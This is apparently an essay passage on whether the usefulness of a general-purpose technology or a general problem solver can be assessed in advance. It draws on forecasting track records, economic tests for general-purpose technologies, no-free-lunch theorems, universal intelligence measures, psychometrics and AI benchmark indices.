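One such list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. The first item was a wide range of applications for lasers, including measuring, communication, cutting and welding. So seven years after Maiman's demonstration, two outsiders could describe the laser's range of uses fairly well. Their list also included two-way pocket phones, programmed dreams, and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

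Richard Albright had a panel judge the whole list and published the results in 2002. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts correct in computing and communications, but below 50 per cent in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computer components had steadily become cheaper and more powerful, a trend forecasters could extend.

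Kahn and Wiener called all 100 items very likely, so a hit rate below half means they were seriously overconfident. The 80 per cent hit rate in computing is good, but it measures only whether the innovations appeared on time, not whether they had many uses or made money. The steady trend in components was also little help in predicting what programs would be able to do. Simon and Minsky could see computers improving, but the dates they set for machine intelligence were still decades too early.

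Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) examined a wider collection of technology forecasts and also found that those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. One early forecast fits this pattern. Baily and colleagues mention that Edmund Berkeley foresaw in 1949 a machine that could read handwriting, and that the US Post Office put such machines to notable practical use about fifty years later.

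This is modestly encouraging for advance assessment. A forecast that a computing technology will acquire some named ability deserves a fair amount of trust, at least if it extends a measured trend. But these reviews scored only named innovations, so they cannot show how well anyone predicts uses that nobody has named.

### How economists try to spot a general-purpose technology early

Economists have looked for ways to tell whether a technology is broadly useful without naming its uses. They usually start from three criteria in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (working paper 1992, journal version 1995): wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions. The third, called "innovational complementarities" in the paper, means that improving the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. A better electric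 motor, for example, makes it more worthwhile to design new machine tools.

Defenders can use the third criterion to argue for support without relying on anecdotes. Motor makers and toolmakers each gain from the other's inventions, but neither collects the full benefit of its own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides only buy and sell at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late". This is a good reason to subsidise a technology that meets the criteria, but it doesn't help identify which new technologies will meet them.

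**Patent citations.** A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so later citations show where an invention has been useful. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, measured the breadth of a patent's influence as

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is the share of its citations that come from technical field j. If all the citations come from one field, G is 0. If they come equally from ten fields, G is 0.9. They also measured how quickly patenting grew in the citing fields and how long the citations took to arrive.

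On its own, the breadth measure favoured chemicals, partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes. Growth favoured computing, and long delays favoured older, slower fields such as packaging. Hall and Trajtenberg then took the 780 most-cited patents granted between 1967 and 1999 and kept those in the top fifth for breadth, for the breadth of the patents citing them, and for growth. Of the 20 patents that remained, 18 were in information and communication technology, and the other two covered surgical stitches and a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment. The economists called the exercise a "qualified success".

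Their reason was that the patents matched what they already considered the general-purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s. This is a sensible check, but a method must do more than agree with common knowledge to be useful in advance. One of the twenty patents was filed in 1983, and its later owner enforced it against Microsoft and Apple in the era of internet shopping, which the inventor probably did not have in mind. The citations recorded this use only after it had happened. Researchers in this field warn that citation data mean little until about a decade has passed, so a patent from 1983 could not have been assessed reliably until about 1993.

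Employers advertise for people with new skills before the resulting inventions reach the patent office. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used 202 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to compare 21 technologies. For each one, they measured the number of research jobs advertised, those jobs' share of the total, and how evenly the research jobs and the advertisements as a whole were each spread across industries. The scores helped to predict patenting in each technology five years later, even after the economists accounted for earlier patenting.

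In 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, ranked at or near the top on these measures, along with related skills such as data science. But Goldfarb and colleagues say the same exercise would have missed machine learning in 2010, because it did not yet meet the criterion of widespread use. They judged that 3D printing, nanotechnology, the internet of things and blockchain were unlikely to be general-purpose technologies in their current form, though enthusiasts had claimed that all four were.

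This study handles the selection problem better than most because its candidates came from the yearly "hype cycle" lists of Gartner, a research firm, which include technologies that faded, such as Web 2.0. Some of the problem remains, because a technology could be included only if the job data listed it as a skill, so one that employers never asked for would be missing. The method also ranks technologies but sets no pass mark, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they had no settled set of right answers to check the ranking against.

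The earliest of these methods, task exposure, can start as soon as a prototype exists. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) took 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 labelled a task "exposed" if they judged that access to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. About 15 per cent of tasks were exposed with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent with extra software built around the model.

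The result depends heavily on that software, much of which did not exist yet. By the human ratings, only 3 per cent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the existing models alone. Up to 49 per cent had at least half exposed when other generative models and complementary tools were included. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, though they said they were estimating technical feasibility and did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

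Unlike citations and job advertisements, task exposure can show breadth across existing work before adoption begins. But it starts from a list of tasks people already perform. Eloundou and colleagues accept that it will miss new kinds of work, so it would miss many of the unforeseen uses that the argument is about.

### Verdicts on generative AI

Recent assessments of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, are favourable but vary in confidence. In 2025 Baily and colleagues called the case that it is a general-purpose technology "compelling". They thought the evidence was strongest for continuing improvement in the models and weakest for widespread adoption. An OECD working paper from the same year, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, found "considerable potential to qualify" and early signs of all three characteristics.

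In their follow-up paper, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues present more evidence of adoption. A US Census Bureau survey found that about 17 per cent of firms used some form of AI in March 2026, compared with roughly 7 per cent in the team's earlier paper. A McKinsey survey, which leans towards large corporations, put the figure at 88 per cent. Half of American workers told Gallup that they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily. In the abstract, the team reports "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, and in the conclusion, "strong evidence" that it has the potential to be one.

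These two statements are compatible, because it is easier to have potential than to fulfil it. The definitions differ in the same way. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's article refers to the "potential for pervasive use", while a later definition by Bresnahan requires that the technology "is widely used". Nobody can tell whether a technology meets the stricter definition until it has spread, which is why critics say that economists identify general purpose technologies only in hindsight. Goldfarb and colleagues criticise earlier research for this, and point out that by then a manager can no longer profit from knowing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, concede that economic models offer little insight into when the next such technology will appear. The models are more useful for explaining which firms will adopt it once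 somebody has identified it.

The looser definition allows an early verdict, but that verdict is hard to prove wrong. Disappointing early results would not refute it, because firms that invest in a real general-purpose technology often see their measured productivity fall before it rises. Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy gain from generative AI, but say its size and timing could vary widely. If they had named a minimum gain and a date, later economists could score the forecast as Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's.

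## What mathematics says about a problem solver whose problems are unknown

Patents, job advertisements and old forecasts show how well people have judged technologies in advance. Some critics argue that mathematics rules such judgements out. They usually cite the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. By contrast, two computer scientists have defined a formula that scores a machine on every problem a computer could generate. The theorems are correct and the formula is well defined, but what each implies for a real machine depends on how much weight each possible problem gets.

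### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods of search. A problem, f, gives a value to each point in a finite set. A method looks at the points one at a time, never at the same point twice, and knows nothing about the problem except the values it has already seen. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any number of looks m,

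Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Here d is some particular sequence of m values, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds that sequence when it works on problem f. So across all problems, every sequence of results turns up equally often for both methods, and any score that depends only on the results has the same average for both.

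Suppose a desk has three drawers, A, B and C, and each drawer either holds a pen (1) or is empty (0). There are eight possible desks. The table gives the number of drawers a person must open to find a pen.

| Values in A, B, C | Opening A, then B, then C | Opening C, then B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
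| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | no pen | no pen |

Both columns add up to 11, so either order takes an average of 11/7 looks (about 1.57) over the seven desks that contain a pen. The other four orders give the same total. Changing the order during the search doesn't help, because the searcher sees only empty drawers until she finds a pen.

Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem about learning from examples. If someone has opened drawers A and B and must guess whether C holds a pen, two possible desks fit the evidence, and exactly one of them has a pen in C. Averaged over all possible desks, every way of guessing is right half the time.

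It follows, absurd as it sounds, that a method that tries to climb to the highest point of a landscape finds high ground no faster, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that tries to climb down. Any method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others. Wolpert and Macready also tell readers to be very wary of generalising from a method's performance on a few sample problems. This is close to a mathematical version of the measurement objection, because averaged over all logically possible jobs, the candidate who sorted out the doctor's staff rota has no advantage over the candidate who made it worse.

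### Where the weights come from

Now suppose that the owner of the desk always keeps exactly one pen in it, which is in A with probability 0.7, in B with probability 0.2 and in C with probability 0.1. Opening the drawers in the order A, B, C takes

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4

looks on average. The reverse order takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.6. An assessor can therefore say that the first method is much better without knowing where the pen is today.

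The same calculation works for any set of problems:

expected score of a method = Σ P(f) × (the method's score on f)

The problem distribution gives each problem f a probability P(f) of coming up. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that the scores depend only on the method and P(f) only on the world. A method does well to the extent that it scores well on the problems that are likely to come up. An advance assessment therefore needs an assumed problem distribution, but it doesn't need a list of the problems that will actually come up.

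A rough distribution is often enough. The order A, B, C is best whenever a pen is at least as likely to be in A as in B, and at least as likely in B as in C. With millions of possible problems, nobody could write down a probability for each, but an assessor can state a rule, such as "nearby places usually have similar temperatures", or test the method on a sample of problems.

Wolpert argues that a search method can't be justified just by pointing out that real problems are not all equally likely, because a method that wins under one unequal distribution loses under another. His argument answers people who dismiss the theorem on that ground. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search methods. Smith's methods have beaten Jones's most of the time so far. One observer predicts that Smith's will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones's will win from now on. If all possible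 universes are counted equally, the second observer is right as often as the first, even if Jones only ever uses random search.

Wolpert says the theorems formalise worries about induction that go back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Those worries apply to special-purpose tools too. A kettle that has boiled water 500 times fails on the 501st attempt in as many possible universes as it succeeds. A critic who trusts ordinary product tests already assumes that the world is fairly regular, so can't cite the theorems against general tools alone. The critic can still reasonably argue that this assumption is safer for a kettle, which will keep boiling much the same water, than for a tool that may be used on new kinds of problem. But that argument is about evidence, and the theorems have no bearing on it.

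### Real problems have structure

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly when the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems. The set has to be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the values of any problem in the set among the points always gives a problem that is also in the set. The three desks with exactly one pen form a closed set. If the pen is equally likely to be in each drawer, every search order takes two looks on average. But if the owner never uses drawer C, the set is no longer closed, and a sensible searcher leaves C until last.

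Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended this result to problems that are not equally likely. All methods perform equally well on average only if any two problems that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. The desk with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 does not meet this condition.

Igel and Toussaint also calculate how rare closed sets are. The eight desks can form 255 sets of problems, of which 15 are closed. For desks with ten drawers, 2,047 sets are closed, out of a total that has 309 digits. This rarity would settle the matter only if real sets of problems were chosen at random. Their better argument is that most practical problems involve some idea of neighbouring points. On a weather map, places a mile apart rarely differ by thirty degrees. Shuffling the temperatures would put hot and cold places side by side all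 over the map, so the set of realistic maps isn't closed. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), no-free-lunch results for functions on the real numbers hold only in a few extreme cases.

When the condition fails, some methods are better than others, which Igel and Toussaint call the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". An assessor still has to find out which methods are better.

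In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues try to identify the structure that real problems share. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them. Random data almost never have low complexity, since at most about one random string of bits in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. If all data sets were equally likely, nearly all of them would have no pattern anyone could learn. The data sets that Goldblum and colleagues examined were far more compressible than random data.

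Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a method built for one kind of problem would work on another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs to predict the labels. The network did well even though the images had no meaningful spatial pattern. In another experiment, untrained language models with random settings produced simple repeating sequences far more often than coin tosses would. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple patterns helps with many unrelated problems, and that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in arguments about how specialised a learning system must be.

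Wolpert had objected to an earlier argument of this kind, saying that anyone who answers the theorems by favouring short programs has assumed a problem distribution in which short programs are likely. He is right that no proof can establish such a distribution, but Goldblum and colleagues support theirs with measurements, which is how people learn about any distribution. Their evidence is weaker for unforeseen problems. It comes from data sets that people had already collected and labelled, presumably because they expected to find a pattern, and a problem nobody has thought of yet may not resemble them.

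If future problems will come from the same source as the test problems, an assessor can use test results to estimate how well a model will do on them. Suppose someone tries 100 million models on 20,000 examples that none of them has seen, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. With a probability above 99 per cent, that model's error rate on further examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. This guarantee does not hold if the further examples come from a different source.

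### A score over every problem a computer could set

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define general capability without leaving out any problems. Informally, they say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward.

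In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and is rewarded if it is right. With fair coins, guessing one head is right half the time, and no other guess does better. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of tosses and one head in only 32 per cent, so a good agent will notice and switch to guessing two. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward this kind of flexibility. They remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still have been formidable if the rules of chess had changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it.

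The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
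- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The formula therefore weights problems in advance, including those nobody has described. Legg and Hutter considered a larger collection of environments but rejected it, partly because most of those environments would have had little structure for an agent to learn. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply under their weights, because a simple environment normally has a much larger weight than a scrambled version of it.

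The universal intelligence measure shows that capability can be defined without a list of problems, but it doesn't work as a test because nobody can compute K, the length of the shortest program for an environment. To find that program, someone would have to run all the shorter ones and check what each does. Some of them run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A person who finds a 500-bit program knows that K is at most 500, but usually can't rule out a shorter one. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) mentions this difficulty and notes that the formula still makes sense for a smaller set of environments, such as games. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the original as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

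In principle, a tester could make a rough estimate by running an agent in a few thousand random programs and stopping any that take too long. Feeding random bits to a computer as a program produces a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries on average, so random programs occur with about the right weights.

However, the weights depend on which computer the tester uses, because the length of a program depends on its language and K is defined relative to one chosen "reference machine". This hardly matters when people use Kolmogorov complexity to study long strings, because translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula every extra bit halves a weight, so a translation that adds 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

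In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring any agent that a computer can run as close as they liked to the top score. A simplified version of their construction uses an environment with two buttons. Pressing left earns ½ on the first turn, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on, but pressing right even once ends all rewards. The designer of the reference machine gives this environment a program one bit long and adds ten bits to the program of every other environment. The button game then has a weight of ½, and all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. An agent that only presses left therefore scores at least 0.5, while a brilliant agent that first presses right to find out what it does scores less than 0.001.

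Nobody would choose that machine in good faith. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion that people might agree on a standard machine, such as the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This would stop testers from picking a machine to suit a favourite agent. But the problems that are simple for the smallest machine may not be the ones people care about, so a high score would still be weak evidence that an agent is useful.

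*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. This weighting may be fair for an infinite number of problems, most of them patternless. Whether it is a good way to judge an office manager or an AI system depends on whether their work consists mostly of simple problems, which can't be determined from the formula.

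### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had a different reason to think that some things can't be known in advance. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with the wheel. If someone in the Stone Age predicts the invention of the wheel and is asked what a wheel is, they have to describe one, and by then the wheel has been invented.

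Popper also believed he could prove that no predictor, human or machine, can predict all its own future results. A faster predictor outside the first might predict those results, but Popper meant his argument to cover whole societies of predictors, which have no predictor outside them.

If this is right, an assessor can't list all of a technology's uses, at least when some depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. For example, anyone who had fully described VisiCalc in 1950 would have invented the spreadsheet. The argument applies less to uses that need no new idea, such as the Edison company's plan to sell current to factories.

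People can measure a problem solver's ability without knowing the solutions it will find. A person can be confident that a calculator will multiply two ten-digit numbers correctly without knowing the answer, and that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which moves they will play. If predicting success required knowing the solution, nobody could sensibly hire a scientist. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and a claim about capability is such a prediction.

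Popper's argument does pose an indirect problem for measurement. The expected score of a general tool depends on P(f), and the problems people bring to the tool will depend partly on what they learn in the meantime. Hospitals, for example, had no X-ray images to interpret until X-rays were discovered. An assessor can measure performance on today's problems, and perhaps on a broad range of invented ones, but must guess how much weight future problems will have.

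### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers publicly relied on these results to reach opposite conclusions. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems they cannot imagine. He said there were many mathematical arguments for this.

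Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, by no-free-lunch reasoning, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

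In an interview published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said there could never be a completely general intelligence because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. In February 2026 he and three co-authors replied directly to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, brains have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

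A system with limited memory can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Suppose each problem is to apply a rule that gives a yes or no answer to each pattern of 20 yes-or-no inputs. There are 1,048,576 patterns, and so 2^1,048,576 rules. A system with a million bits of memory can store at most 2^1,000,000 different rules, less than one in 2^48,000 of the total. But this count gives every rule equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, and nearly all of the rules left out are patternless tables of answers that nobody will ever need. The fraction that the system can store could easily include almost every problem that people will care about, so the count doesn't show that a general problem solver is impossible in any sense that matters to a buyer.

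Goldfeder and colleagues make the same mistake when they call Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence infeasible. They argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter's weights fall off steeply, and one skill can serve many tasks, so an agent doesn't have to divide its effort equally. A measure can also rank agents even if none of them scores high.

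Hassabis's argument has a gap too. The machine in Turing's proof only runs programs that somebody gives it. Learning means finding the right program from examples, and the no-free-lunch theorem concerns that step. With unlimited memory and data, a system could store the answer to every question of a given length, but then no question of that length would be new to it. Even a programmable pocket calculator is general in Turing's sense, so this generality can't explain why a brain solves problems better.

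The exchange about chess is more useful because it concerns actual abilities. LeCun said that humans "suck" at chess, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is good only by human standards. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. These inventions are better evidence of general capability than the appeal to Turing machines, since nobody 50,000 years ago could have listed aircraft design among the uses of a brain. However, this evidence leaves out the problems that humans never solved or never noticed, which was LeCun's point about imagination.

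Some of the disagreement is only about the word "general". LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would eventually match human intelligence in every domain, and Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. They say it has a clear metric, which is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. François Chollet's definition of intelligence is also based on how efficiently a system learns. But a system may adapt quickly to new card games and slowly to new languages, so the tester still has to decide which new tasks are important and how much to weight each.

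## Predicting performance on new problems from scores on old ones

An assessor normally has scores only on old problems, whichever new ones she thinks important. She can't use mathematics alone to work out how well those scores predict performance on the new problems, because that depends on what the old and new problems have in common. Psychologists have studied this question in people for more than a century, and researchers who test AI models have borrowed many of their methods.

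### The common factor in people's test scores

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between the marks of pupils at a preparatory school. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Marks in classics correlated 0.83 with marks in French and 0.70 with marks in mathematics. Even the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated 0.66 with classics. Later psychologists also found positive correlations between the tests in almost every collection of mental tests they tried.

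Spearman proposed that every test draws partly on one general ability, which he called g, and partly on something peculiar to that test. If he was right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their "loadings", meaning each test's own correlation with g. Suppose that a large number of candidates for the doctor's office job attempt all three of her trial tasks. Their scores correlate 0.56 for the rota and the budget, 0.48 for the rota and the letter, and 0.42 for the budget and the letter. The loading a of the rota then satisfies

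a² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

so a is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the budget and 0.6 for the letter. The doctor has never observed g, but if there is one she should trust the rota most.

A model with a single common factor can nearly always be made to fit three tests, so the fit is no evidence for it. Four tests can be used to check the model. If it is right, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair should give the same product however the tests are paired. For classics, French, English and mathematics, Spearman's figures give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close for one small school. In large modern collections of tests, the biggest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in scores. The rest comes from narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, and from features specific to each test.

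In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without any general ability. If the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test uses a lot of them, any two tests will share some, and their scores will correlate. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right. Under either theory, the doctor needs to know how much a new task has in common with her three old ones, and she can't learn that from the correlations among the old ones.

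### How well ability tests predict work

Hiring is a good way to test the idea, because psychologists did not write general ability tests for any particular job. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring methods and put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. Their figure came from US Employment Service data on more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs. It applied to jobs of medium complexity, and the correlation was 0.23 for unskilled jobs and 0.58 for managers and professionals. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the overall estimate to 0.31. The next year Sackett and another team pooled 153 samples from this century and got 0.22.

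Squaring the correlation r between test scores and performance gives the share of the variance in performance that the scores account for. A more intuitive measure is the probability that the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Estimate | Correlation | Variance accounted for | Higher scorer is the better worker |
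|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% of pairs |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% of pairs |
| Samples from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% of pairs |

A coin toss would pick the better worker in 50 per cent of pairs.

Most of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from a change in one statistical correction. Researchers can usually compare scores with performance only among people who already have the job. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, everyone in the data has a fairly high score, and a correlation of 0.50 among all applicants shrinks to about 0.33 among those hired. Schmidt and Hunter therefore adjusted the observed correlations upwards. Sackett and colleagues objected that this adjustment was too large, because most of the studies had tested existing staff whom employers had chosen by other means, which had narrowed the range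 of scores much less. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that other methods of hiring also favour able people, so some adjustment is still needed. The true figure may lie between the two estimates.

"Performance" in this research mostly means a supervisor's rating. Both estimates are corrected for the fact that two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, but the correction can't remove a bias that supervisors share, such as favoring cheerful workers over competent ones.

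General ability tests also rank below some other methods in the 2022 estimates. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, are estimated at 0.42, and tests of job knowledge at 0.40. An employer who knows the job can therefore choose a better method than a general test, but the doctor, who is hiring six months early, can't yet write a test of job knowledge.

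### Whether problem solving is one skill or many

Some psychologists doubt that there is much general problem-solving skill. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put back about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four when the position came from a real game, but the master did no better when the pieces were placed at random. The master's advantage depended on recognising familiar patterns and didn't extend to a slightly different task with the same board. The educational psychologist John Sweller argues on similar grounds that schools can't do much to teach general problem solving, because expertise is mostly knowledge of a subject.

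Large surveys seem to support the opposite conclusion. In 2012 the OECD's PISA programme gave about 85,000 fifteen-year-olds in 44 countries problems that needed little school knowledge, such as working out how to use an unfamiliar ticket machine. Scores correlated 0.81 with mathematics and 0.75 with reading. The OECD estimated that about 68 per cent of the variation in problem-solving scores reflected skills that its tests of mathematics, reading and science also measured.

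These findings are compatible because the chess experiment is about whether a person's skill transfers to a new kind of problem, while the survey is about whether the same people tend to do well at several kinds. Someone who learns quickly may become good at chess, algebra and ticket machines by learning each separately. In Hunter's analyses, ability was related to job performance largely through knowledge of the job, which is consistent with this explanation.

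An ability test would then partly predict how much someone will learn. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the idea to AI. A new office manager keeps learning after her interview, whereas a language model has usually finished its training before anyone tests it. The model can still learn from the instructions and examples a user supplies.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A plain average score mixes up how able a test-taker is with how hard the test was. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing, separates the two. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

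P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

In the Rasch model, raising ability by one unit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every question, whether easy or hard. The comparison between two test-takers therefore comes out the same whichever questions they answer, which would be very useful to an assessor who doesn't know the future questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* lists this "test-free measurement" among the reasons some specialists treat the Rasch model as the only proper model of measurement. But real test-takers may not fit the model. If one test-taker is better at algebra and another at history, no single difference in ability describes how they compare in both subjects.

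Item response theory also allows comparisons between test-takers who took different exams. Suppose model A scores 73 per cent on benchmark X and 50 per cent on benchmark Y. Its ability is one unit above the difficulty of X and equal to that of Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. Model B has never taken X but scores 73 per cent on Y. Its ability is therefore one unit above the difficulty of Y and two units above that of X, and the formula predicts a score of 88 per cent on X.

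Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and works out how hard each one is from the models that took several of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. A further number, which I will write as α, sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability:

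expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

If α is large, a slightly better model scores much higher on the benchmark, which soon becomes too easy to be useful. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch originally set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Because the scale outlasts any one benchmark, researchers can use it to follow progress for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

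The index can predict a model's score on a benchmark that the model has never been tested on, but only after other models have been tested on it, because the benchmark has no difficulty value until then. The curves in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are therefore much less helpful for problems that are new to everyone than for problems that are new to one model.

### How many factors AI models have

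One number can summarise 41 benchmarks only if their scores mostly rise and fall together. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for patterns that would be lost in a single number. The largest factor was again general capability. There was also a second, smaller factor. Models scored high on it if they did well as agents but were relatively weak at mathematics and images, and low if they showed the opposite pattern. Burnham called this factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored so high on it.

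*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further and gives every model four abilities, which each benchmark weights differently. Two models with the same index value can then suit different buyers, just as two computers with the same SPEC score can. (Models that tie on an index can also differ at real work for reasons that no benchmark captures.)

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie models' scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, cite this disagreement as a sign that such factors depend on the particular models and tests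 sampled. A factor found in a human population is likely to turn up again a decade later because human populations change slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

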